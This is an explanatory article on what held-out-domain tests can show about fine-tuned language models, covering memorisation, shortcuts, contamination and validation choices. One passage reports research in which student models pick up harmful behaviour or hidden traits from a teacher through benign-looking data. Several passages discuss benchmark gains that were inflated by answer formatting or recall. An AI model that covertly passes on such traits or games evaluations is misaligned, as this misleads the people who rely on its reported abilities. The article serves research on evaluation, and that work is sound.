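# Testing Fine-Tuned Models on Held-Out Domains: What Out-of-Distribution Results Can Establish

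## Fine-tuning, domains and held-out tests

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, targeted dataset. Developers use it to give a model a skill or habit it doesn't have, such as answering in a fixed format, refusing certain requests, or saying "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. No dataset covers every situation in which people will later use the model, so researchers who study fine-tuning often want to know whether the new behaviour also appears in situations the training examples did not cover. They can test this by keeping a whole domain (a class of inputs that share a subject, source or setting, such as medical questions) out of the training data and then testing the model on it. This is called a held-out domain.

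Suppose a team wants a model to admit uncertainty. It writes 3,000 questions, a thousand each on medicine, law and personal finance. Some have a settled answer, and others don't give enough information to settle the matter. The team also writes a response to each question that either answers it plainly or states what is unknown and what would resolve it. It fine-tunes the model on 2,700 of these pairs. None of the training questions is about cars. The same people then write 300 questions about car repair, in the same style and with the same mix of settled and unsettled cases, so that a model cannot score well by hedging on every question.

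The team could explain either a good or a bad result on car repair in more than one way. If the model does well, it may have learned a general habit from fine-tuning, or it may already have hedged sensibly about cars beforehand. If it does badly, it may have learned something that applies only to medicine, law and finance, or the graders may want something different from an answer about brakes.

### The stages of training

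Developers first pre-train a language model on an enormous body of text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Pre-training alone does not make it follow instructions, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out.

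The next stage is midtraining, which Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* as more next-token prediction on a deliberately chosen mix of general text and extra mathematics, code and question-and-answer material. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, found no standard definition of the term and used it for any phase between pre-training and post-training, the collective name for the stages that follow.

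In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is what the uncertainty team does, the data are pairs of a prompt *x* and an example response *y*, and the model learns to reproduce the response. Formally, the developer adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability of each token of the response given the prompt and the response so far. This is the pre-training objective again, except that only the response counts.

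In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own response rather than copying an example. A scoring rule assigns that response a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The choice of rule matters a good deal for uncertainty. The usual rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also has the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and subtracts (*q* − *c*)² from the usual reward, where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A wrong answer then scores −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and −0.01 at 10 per cent.

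The later stages of training use far less data than the earlier ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models with fully public training data: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion of midtraining, another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts the model can handle, and then SFT, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse responses) and RL. For SmolLM3, also openly documented, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, roughly one token in 300. The uncertainty team's 2,700 pairs, at a few hundred tokens each, total about a million tokens. So nearly everything in the model's answer to a question about cars comes from earlier stages, which almost certainly included a lot of text about cars. "Held out" here means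 held out of the fine-tuning data, and exposure in earlier stages is a separate problem.

### The random split

Researchers usually test a trained model by collecting one set of examples, shuffling it, training on most of it and testing on the rest. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) note that for decades researchers required only that the test set differ from the training set, and typically ensured this with a random split. The uncertainty team can test the same way on the 300 medical, legal and financial questions it did not train on, provided it picked them at random.

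The method assumes that training and test items are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. If so, the test score is an unbiased estimate of the model's score on all further items from that source, with an error that shrinks as the test grows. If the model handles 240 of the 300 questions properly, its estimated success rate is 80 per cent, give or take about 4.5 points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That estimate applies only to medical, legal and financial questions by the same writers in the same style.

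Performance can drop sharply outside the source domain. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, recount an experiment by Torralba and Efros in which a classifier trained to recognise people in the image collection Caltech101 scored 99.6 per cent on that collection and 11.8 per cent on another, LabelMe.

A distribution fully describes which items a source produces and how often. An in-distribution (ID) test uses new items from the source of the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test, such as a test on a held-out domain, uses items from a different source.

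Training can improve ID results while making OOD results worse. Damani and colleagues trained a model by RL on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested it there and on six other question sets. One of their measures was expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. With the plain right-or-wrong reward, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on the other six sets. A team that ran only the ID test would have concluded that training improved calibration. With the confidence penalty, the error fell to 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other sets, so the improvement carried over, though the model remained much worse calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

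### What changes when the domain changes

Zhou and colleagues define a domain formally as a joint distribution over inputs *x* and right answers *y*. Any such distribution splits into two factors,

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

where *p*(*x*) is how often each input occurs and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely each answer is to be the right one for that input. Domains can differ in either factor or in both.

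Covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is the same in both.

Concept shift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Hupkes and colleagues give the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. (They call this label shift, a name that other authors keep for a change in how common each answer is.)

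The distinction matters most when a model scores badly. Under covariate shift, some rule works in both the training and test domains, and the model has failed to learn it. Under concept shift, a model that correctly applies what it learned will get the new items wrong. Hupkes and colleagues note that when training and test data contradict each other about the same example, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation.

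Car repair looks like covariate shift, because the questions are new but the rule (answer if the information settles the matter, and otherwise say what is missing) should be the same. The team can't check this assumption directly from the data, because no car question also appears in the training set with an answer to compare. It could easily fail in places. For example, the training responses to unsettled medical questions might all recommend seeing a doctor before doing anything. Graders of the car answers may then treat "see a mechanic" as a dodge when the owner could simply check the oil, and mark the model down for doing what the team taught it. Hupkes and colleagues warn that a change of textual domain often unintentionally changes the right answers in this way.

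### Where to cut

The formal definition fits any collection of data, so it does not help decide where one domain ends and another begins. Zhou and colleagues list benchmarks whose domains are hospitals, product categories, camera positions and, in one speech dataset, 1,888 individual speakers. For text, *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls "domain" an overloaded term with no agreed meaning.

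People do not reliably recognise domains either. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of about 9,100 sentences by genre and topic. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For genre, kappa was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages. For ten broad topics, it was about 0.52 regardless of how much text the annotators saw.

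In practice, researchers divide data into domains by subject, source, format or task. Source is the easiest to use because every dataset already has a name. *DEMix Layers* (2021) explicitly treats the dataset a document came from as its domain. But two datasets can differ in nearly everything or in hardly anything. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) distinguishes a text's provenance from its topic and genre, and cautions that provenance may be useless for adapting a translation system unless it also corresponds to topic or genre.

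When domains are defined by dataset, the label "OOD" also covers very different shifts. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to report its uncertainty on two sets of factual questions, including the trivia collection TriviaQA, and uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as the OOD test. TriviaQA was one of the OOD tests for the HotpotQA model of Damani and colleagues. Moving from trivia to arithmetic changes both the subject and the kind of thinking involved, whereas HotpotQA and TriviaQA are both sets of factual questions, and much of the difference between them is that HotpotQA supplies paragraphs to read.

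The subject of a web page is only weakly related to its format. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted the same web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The normalised mutual information between the two labels was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means that knowing one label doesn't help in guessing the other and 1 means that it determines the other completely. A team that holds out a subject has therefore usually not held out a format. If the medical, legal and financial training questions that call for hedging are all long first-person stories, a model could learn to hedge whenever it sees a long first-person story, and it would also do well when tested on car owners' stories. If the team instead changes both subject and format, training on medical questions from exam papers and testing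 on car questions from a web forum, it can't tell which change caused a bad score.

The closest real counterpart to the car-repair example is in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, where Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned two models to state a numerical confidence with each answer. They put each question to the model several times, recorded how often it gave its most common answer, and used the accuracy that usually went with that level of consistency as the training target. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (expert-level multiple-choice questions). Calibration improved a great deal on new questions from the same datasets; GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on GSM8K, for example, fell from 0.75 to 0.04. It also improved, but by less, on medical questions, legal questions and questions about common misconceptions,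 none of which came from the training datasets.

Steyvers and colleagues also changed the task, showing the model two questions and having it pick the one it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on stated confidence did not reliably help with this comparison, or vice versa. Whether the training "generalised" therefore depends on whether one means to new subjects or to new tasks. The medical test was a new dataset, but its subject was not entirely new, since MMLU-Pro includes questions on health.

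The car-repair test has the same writers, style and task as the training data and differs only in subject. A good score would therefore be little evidence that the model admits uncertainty when a user pastes in a forty-page repair manual, or when it has to order the parts itself.

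## How an unseen domain separates transfer from memorisation

A model's score can rise after fine-tuning for at least four reasons, and they have different implications for questions outside the training data.

The model may have memorised its training examples. If so, it does well on questions that match those examples, but on new questions it does no better than it did before fine-tuning.

A fine-tuned model may have learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training domains only because of an accidental pattern in them. Suppose the training questions about uncertainty tend to end with "What should I do?" when they have no settled answer. The model could learn to hedge whenever those words appear, whether or not any information is missing.

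The model may have learned a general rule, which works in other domains for the same reason it works in the training domains. The rule about missing information that the uncertainty team hopes to teach is an example.

Or it may have learned very little. Perhaps the original model could already identify questions that lacked information, but its answers rarely mentioned this or did so in a form that the graders did not credit. Fine-tuning would then only make an existing ability more visible.

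| Explanation | Training items | New items, same domains | Held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | Large gain | No gain, except on near-copies of training items | No gain |
| Shortcut | Large gain | Large gain | No gain, unless the same regularity occurs there |
| General rule | Large gain | Large gain | Gain, perhaps smaller if the domain is harder |
| Existing ability or answer format | Gain | About the same gain | Gain wherever the model already had the ability |

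Several of these explanations can be true at once, each accounting for part of the gain. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions, predicts that a gain that comes mainly from format should spread across topics, regardless of which topics were in the training data.

### The uncertainty example in numbers

In an invented example, the uncertainty team's model handles 30 per cent of questions properly in every domain before fine-tuning. Afterwards it handles 95 per cent of the training questions properly and 85 per cent of new questions about medicine, law and finance. If the model had only memorised its training examples, it would still handle about 30 per cent of the new questions properly, so most of the gain must have another source. Memorisation may still explain the 10-point gap between training questions and new ones. The other explanations all predict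 a high score on new questions from the same domains, so the in-distribution test cannot distinguish between them.

The team runs its 300 questions about car repair, and the model scores 32 per cent. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so this is not a detectable improvement on 30 per cent. A general rule that covers cars would have raised the score, and so would an existing ability to spot what a car question leaves out. The most likely remaining explanation is that the model learned a shortcut, along with some memorisation.

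This elimination isn't conclusive. The original model may know enough about medicine to notice a gap in a medical question but too little about cars to notice one in a car question, so its existing ability would show up only in medicine. Or the model may have learned the general rule but score lower because of concept shift.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded equivalents of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, though the second half had no equivalents in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent there when guessing would give about 24, and a test that hard may not show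 a modest improvement. For MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the team trained on exact copies of half the items. Accuracy rose by 17 points on those items and 9 on the rest, which suggests that memorisation accounted for part of the gain.

Suppose the model scores 60 per cent on car repair instead. The fine-tuning data contained no car questions, so stored fine-tuning examples cannot account for the extra 30 points. A shortcut that works only in medicine, law and finance can't either. A general rule or existing ability could. The 25 points between 60 and 85 remain unexplained. Car questions may be harder, or part of the score in the training domains may rest on a shortcut that fails on cars.

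### When the ability was already there

A good score on a held-out domain does not rule out ability the model had before fine-tuning, and some reported transfer has turned out to be mostly such ability. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined released models that developers had trained by RL on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, and that also scored higher on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Evaluators usually use a program called an answer extractor to find the answer in the model's text and compare it with the key. Asked for a runner's average speed, one original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RL-trained successor also chose B, but put the letter in a typeset box, as mathematicians do with a final result. An extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks only the successor correct.

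Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with extractors copied from public code and once with an extractor that accepts a stated answer in either form. In the main result, which covers four pairs of original and RL-trained models of about 7 billion parameters each on three benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the more tolerant one. So 82 per cent of the reported gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The share was 77 per cent when language models replaced the tolerant extractor.

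I would not expect that share everywhere, and neither does Lyu.

On a pair of models with 32 billion parameters, trained with a different recipe, the figure was about 2 per cent, because the original model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it. Lyu also wrote the prompts and chose to use box-reading extractors on these benchmarks, so the 82 per cent is not an estimate for developers' published gains.

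The uncertainty team faces a similar risk if its graders look for a set phrase such as "I can't tell from this". A model that used to write "it depends how worn the pads are" would score higher on car questions just by adopting the phrase.

Even when an improvement isn't due to format, the model may have had the underlying skill before fine-tuning. Giving the original model many attempts can help test this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) takes 29 grade-school maths problems that a model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and samples the original model 64 times on each. It concludes that RL mainly brings out existing capability, though long training can add to it. Over 2,000 further training steps, accuracy under a lenient reading of the answers rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which a change of format would not explain.

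*How2Everything* applies the same fine-tuning to versions of Olmo 3 7B saved at different points in pre-training. The gain from RL grew from 3.6 points for a version 10 per cent of the way through to 20.3 points for the finished one. The paper treats this as evidence that the gain doesn't come from learning the format, which a weak version should be able to learn about as easily as a strong one. That seems right, but the result does little to rule out that RL brings out ability the model already had, since a model with more pre-training has more ability to bring out.

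### The argument in four steps

The case for treating success on a held-out domain as evidence of transfer runs as follows:

1. The domain was absent from all of the model's training.
2. The fine-tuned model beats comparison models on that domain.
3. Recall cannot explain the gain, so something the model learned carries over.
4. What carries over to this domain will carry over elsewhere.

It is hard to prove that a domain is absent from the data of a model pre-trained on trillions of tokens. The comparison is only as good as the models in it, and the last step generalises from one domain to all the others. The inference in step 3 also has problems.

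It counts against recall only if "all training" includes pre-training, because fine-tuning can bring out text that the model stored earlier. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on one author's novels can make a model reproduce passages by unrelated authors from its pre-training data. Comparing the model's scores before and after fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because subtracting 30 from 60 removes the recall that the original model already showed but leaves in any recall that fine-tuning unlocked.

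In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated an apparent case of memorisation. Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models get better at mathematics under RL even when the rewards are random. A random reward doesn't depend on which answers are right, so it cannot teach a mathematical rule. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a standard test set. The model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

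Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised, and repeated the RL on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar split between model families. Training with incorrect rewards substantially raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, while accuracy stayed low for a Llama and an OLMo model.

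Recall probably doesn't explain the whole gain, however. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only brought the model up to the score it already reached without its chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message, so that part is a format effect. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo-2 were trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model. Long arithmetic expressions also differ from MATH-500 in more than the model's prior exposure to them. The model may have shown no gain there because it had no unused arithmetic skill for random rewards to bring out.

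For the uncertainty team, the two explanations are hard to separate even in principle. The model was probably trained on many forum threads in which a mechanic answers a vague question by asking for the mileage. If fine-tuning on medicine makes it reply in the same way, it is both drawing on stored text about cars and using an ability it already had.

### Measuring memorisation directly

Researchers can also check whether a model has memorised its fine-tuning data. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples from each of several common datasets. They then gave each model 12, 16 or 20 consecutive tokens from a training example, and counted the example as memorised if the model, always choosing its most probable next token, reproduced the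 next 20 tokens exactly. Without countermeasures, the memorised share averaged 12.2 per cent for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 25.7 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model.

This test is all or nothing, so Slack and Al Moubayed added a score for partial overlap. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens. For each example *i*, they compute *M*ᵢ, the fraction of 4-, 5- and 6-grams that match between the model's continuation and the true one, wherever in the text they occur. The score for a dataset *D* is the average as a percentage:

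$$\text{n-gram score} = \frac{100}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} M_i.$$

A 20-token continuation contains 17 4-grams, 16 5-grams and 15 6-grams, 48 in all. A model that got the first ten tokens right and the rest wrong would match 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 of these, or 37.5 per cent, but an exact-match test would count none of the continuation as memorised. Examples that a model later reproduced in full tended to have raised overlap scores one epoch (one pass through the training data) earlier.

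A model can memorise training examples while getting better at new ones, so a high score does not show that its gains come from recall. Slack and Al Moubayed found that memorisation rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before performance on new examples had peaked. *How2Everything* shows that stored text can contribute little to a score. It repeats certain documents up to ten times in midtraining and then tests the model on instructions taken from them. For Olmo 3 7B, perplexity on the documents (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) fell from 10.4 with no exposure to 1.4 with ten. The score on the instructions rose only from 14.0 to 16.5, and peaked at 17.3 after a single exposure.

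A low score is not conclusive either, because n-grams capture only wording. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al. (2025) distinguish verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the model retains the content in different words, and stylistic memorisation, where it retains the formatting or favourite phrases with different content. They note that models very often learn facts and styles without reproducing any document that contains them.

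Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same task as a test question, or supply the key to solving it, in different words. They found at least one for every MBPP problem. A filter that uses shared 13-grams to keep test questions out of training data caught 0.1 per cent of the matching pairs for MBPP and 6.1 per cent for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

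Overlap can also overstate memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed found high memorisation in categories such as medical text, and suggest that repetitive, templated wording causes it. If most of the uncertainty team's medical responses end with the same advice to see a doctor, a model that has learned to give that advice will score as though it had memorised individual responses. Slack and Al Moubayed's tests also cover only the model's most probable continuation, so they can miss text that would appear under other sampling methods.

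### Templates and vocabulary shared with the training set

Even if the team could rule out recall entirely, what carried over from medicine, law and finance to cars might not be the general rule. The same people wrote all the questions, so the unsettled ones about cars probably also end with "What should I do?", and a model that reacts to that phrase could reach 60 per cent. Step 3 would still be true as worded, because training in one domain changed behaviour in another, which counts as transfer, but the team would not have the behaviour it wanted.

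A held-out domain therefore rules out only the shortcuts that fail there. The team could test for this shortcut by rewriting the car questions so that the phrase is equally common in settled and unsettled cases, but it can't do that for regularities it hasn't noticed.

This objection applies only when the domains share features that accompany the right answer by accident. Shared vocabulary alone is not enough, since any two domains in the same language have that, and even a general rule has to respond to something in the text. For example, the owner not giving the mileage is a feature of the text that bears on whether the question has an answer, while the phrase "What should I do?" has no bearing on it.

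FictionalQA lets researchers vary what the training and test sets share. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts, about invented events. The held-out set can contain either new events in familiar styles or familiar events in a new style. Training on the documents improved the models' answers to questions about the events, but some results suggested that the models might be relying on general features of the fictional data rather than on individual facts.

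### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a shared source can inflate a test score. The study used about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious, from 18 public datasets to study classifiers that separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. Each classifier is a simple statistical model that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The language model itself is not fine-tuned, but the problem of shortcuts is the same.

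Ordinary cross-validation randomly divides the prompts into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four, so prompts from every dataset end up in both the training and test data. Leave-one-dataset-out trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two closely related datasets for this purpose, which left 17.

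The main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random ordinary one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets left out. Across four language models, this gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. On six datasets with their own official test sets, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same dataset.

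There is good evidence that shortcuts were available. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only ordinary ones, so anything that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the language model's internal features 96.6 per cent of the time. Fomin also took the 50 features with the most weight in the malicious-prompt classifier and checked whether leaving out any one dataset cut a feature's weight by more than half. This happened for 28 per cent of the features with Llama-3.1-8B and 44 per cent with Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14 to 56 per cent under other reasonable cut-offs.

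It is less clear that these shortcuts caused the gap. When Fomin removed the 14 features identified in Llama-3.1-8B, AUC changed by only 0.1 point, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts explain the gap. Datasets with only one kind of prompt cannot fully explain it either, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both kinds. Some of the gap may reflect datasets that are harder or that define "malicious" differently.

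A dataset left out of training can still duplicate or resemble the data the classifier was trained on. Fomin found that 10.5 per cent of prompts, all of them ordinary, had exact duplicates in other datasets, and expects that removing them would widen the gap. Similar datasets cause the same problem even without copying. Accuracy on two closely similar collections of harmful requests fell from 71.1 per cent when Fomin left out one at a time to 44.6 per cent when both were left out together. For the two other malicious categories tested, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by one percentage point or less.

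## What counts as zero prior exposure

The argument for transfer depends on the held-out domain being absent from all of the model's training. Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024), in *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, give the usual requirement as zero examples from the target domain during training. A researcher can easily check this for a small image classifier trained once on a few thousand pictures. A language model goes through several phases of training, often at different organisations, and the uncertainty team controls only the last. The team's model can also pick up information about car repair even if its dataset contains no car questions.

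### Routes of exposure

The largest source of exposure is pre-training text, which probably includes forum threads about cars that already show the behaviour the team wants to teach. It cannot include the team's 300 test questions if the team wrote them after pre-training ended. Exposure to test questions lets a model recall answers, while exposure to the subject or the behaviour gives it an ability that fine-tuning on medicine might bring out.

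Midtraining uses far less text than pretraining, but that text often includes question-and-answer material, so more of it may resemble a car-repair test than its size suggests.

Earlier fine-tuning matters if the team starts from a released chat model. The developer's training examples may include questions about a strange engine noise, answered by asking when the noise occurs. In that case, the developer has already trained the model to admit uncertainty about cars.

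Reinforcement learning exposes a model to a domain through its environments. An environment is a set of tasks and the program or model that scores attempts at them. The scorer can pass on information that no training text contains. For example, if it rewards asking for the mileage, the model learns to ask. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a related effect in distillation, where a student model learns from a teacher model. In one version, the student wrote every response itself, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token. When the teacher had been fine-tuned on harmful responses, the student also became more harmful, even though all the prompts were benign. The effect was stronger than when the student trained on text the teacher had written.

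A model trained on synthetic data, meaning data written by another model, can pick up traits that the data doesn't visibly contain. Askin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a teacher model that preferred owls generated number sequences, and a student model trained on them came to prefer owls too. In their own experiments, they kept the teacher fixed and changed the data. The data affected how much harmful behaviour the student picked up, but the teacher determined which domains and tasks showed it most strongly. So if the uncertainty team has another model write its medical, legal and financial responses, the result on cars may partly reflect how that model handles cars. The students in these experiments started from the same model as their teachers, so the risk may be smaller when an unrelated model writes the data.

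*Learning protein representations with conformational dynamics* takes a partial precaution. It trains on protein shapes that another model generated, and its test set excludes any protein that shares 30 per cent or more of its sequence with an item in that model's pre-training data. This requires access to the pre-training data, which a team using a commercial model to write responses won't have.

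Finally, the team may save ten versions of its model during fine-tuning and keep the one that scores highest on the car questions. The training data contains no car questions, but the car scores have influenced which model the team reports.

### Three different claims

If the team writes that its model "had never seen car repair", it might mean that cars were absent from the team's own 2,700 training pairs, from all of the model's fine-tuning (including the developer's), or from all of its training, including pre-training.

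A study of a web-trained model can usually show only that a domain was absent from the study's own training set, which the team can verify by reading the data. OpenAI's exclusion of health data from a single dataset supports a claim of this kind. To show that cars were absent from all fine-tuning, the team would have to start from a model that has only been pre-trained, or from one with public fine-tuning data, such as Olmo 3. The claim that cars were absent from every phase of training is plainly false. The same claim about a more obscure domain might be true, but the team would need to search the whole training corpus to find out.

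Researchers sometimes check for overlap with only one phase of training, then draw a conclusion about the whole model. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026) describes a protein language model, which is trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text. The paper compares its test sets with the 726,922 sequences used for fine-tuning. It reports no exact matches, but about 10 per cent of test items shared at least 70 per cent of their sequence with a training item, and 80.9 per cent of the structural types in one test set also occurred in training. The paper concludes that its results reflect generalisation rather than memorisation of training sequences. But the comparison leaves out the roughly 90 million proteins used in pre-training. The paper also describes its test as one of distant members of known structural types, which is weaker than a test on an unseen domain.

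The claim that the study's own training set excludes the held-out domain is still useful when the team compares its model with the untuned one. Both models went through the same pre-training, midtraining and earlier fine-tuning, so if the untuned model handles 30 per cent of car questions properly and the fine-tuned one 60 per cent, the difference must come from something that happened during the study. If the team's data contain nothing about cars, and the graders aren't just rewarding a new format, then training on medicine, law and finance has changed how the model answers questions about cars. This transfer may be all the team needs, because its users will mostly ask about subjects that the pre-training text covers.

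The comparison cannot show that the model would do the same in a domain that was new to it in every phase of training. Fine-tuning may have brought out a habit the model picked up from mechanics' forums, and the model would have no such habit in an unfamiliar subject. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* argues similarly that, for protein models, unknown exposure in pre-training doesn't invalidate transfer learning but does change the interpretation, and that authors should be conservative about claiming generalisation from scratch.

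Subtracting the baseline also doesn't remove exposure that enters during the study. The untuned model was not trained on the synthetic responses or chosen for its car score, so the effects of that training and selection would remain in the 30-point difference.

### Choosing settings without the held-out domain

Every fine-tuning run requires the team to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update and the number of passes through the data, by some score. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three rules for making this choice, which researchers often use without saying which one they used.

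Under training-domain validation, the team sets aside some of its medical, legal and financial questions and trains a model on the rest with each candidate setting. It then keeps the setting whose model scores best on the pooled set-aside questions. This method assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, but a held-out test is supposed to put that assumption in doubt.

Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real test. For each candidate setting λ, the team trains one model on medicine and law and scores it on finance, then does the same with law and medicine left out in turn. With *k* training domains, it chooses

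$$\hat\lambda = \arg\max_\lambda \frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{k} A_e(\lambda),$$

where *A*ₑ(λ) is the accuracy on domain *e* of a model trained on the other *k* − 1. It then retrains on all *k* domains with the chosen setting. The assumption here is that the training domains and the test domain are all draws from one larger population of domains. The rule costs *k* runs per setting instead of one, and each of those runs uses less data than the final model will.

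Test-domain validation, also called oracle selection, picks the setting that scores best on questions from the test domain. This leaks information about that domain into the choice. If the test domain is cars and a small number of training passes happens to suit it, the team will learn this from the labelled car questions and use it, which it could not do for a domain it had never seen. Choosing the settings on one set of car questions and reporting results on another removes the benefit of luck on particular questions, but the settings are still fitted to cars.

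Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to compare methods. They report it separately and limit it to 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm, one for each setting tried, with no choosing among versions saved during a run. They trained 45,900 neural networks on seven collections of images, each divided into domains. With ordinary training, average accuracy on the test domains was 67.0 per cent under training-domain validation, 63.8 under leave-one-domain-out and 68.9 under the oracle. Using the test domain for selection therefore raised accuracy by about 2 points over training-domain validation. That gain is larger than the advantage of any specialised method they tested over ordinary training, which was at most one point on average under the same selection rule.

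The low average for leave-one-domain-out comes mostly from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digit images in which the domain affects the correct label. Without that dataset, the three averages are 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7. The effect of the leak also varies by dataset. The oracle added 5.5 points on Terra Incognita, whose domains are camera locations, and nothing on Office-Home.

Testing on a left-out domain is closer to the situation the model will face, so Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, built a selection rule around it. From 64 candidate settings, the rule keeps the 16 with the best pooled validation scores. It then scores each of these by its average accuracy on left-out training domains minus the standard deviation across those domains, and picks the highest. Zaveri designed the rule on two image collections, looking freely at the test-domain results,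 and froze it before using two others. On the 14 test domains in the second pair of collections, the rule beat ordinary pooled validation by 0.097 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It lost on nine of the 14, and individual results ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7.

Zaveri's earlier rule, which weighted the average and the worst left-out domain equally, slightly lowered accuracy on product reviews (by 0.344 points, with an interval from −0.651 to −0.045). These results don't show that the two approaches are equivalent, and fine-tuned language models may behave differently from small classifiers. But they give the uncertainty team little reason to do three times as many runs.

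Another option is to validate on a domain used in neither training nor the final test, as *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) does for some of its experiments. The team could write a hundred questions about plumbing and choose its settings on those, which keeps cars unseen. This assumes that settings that work for plumbing also work for cars, which seems safer than assuming the same of settings that work for medicine.

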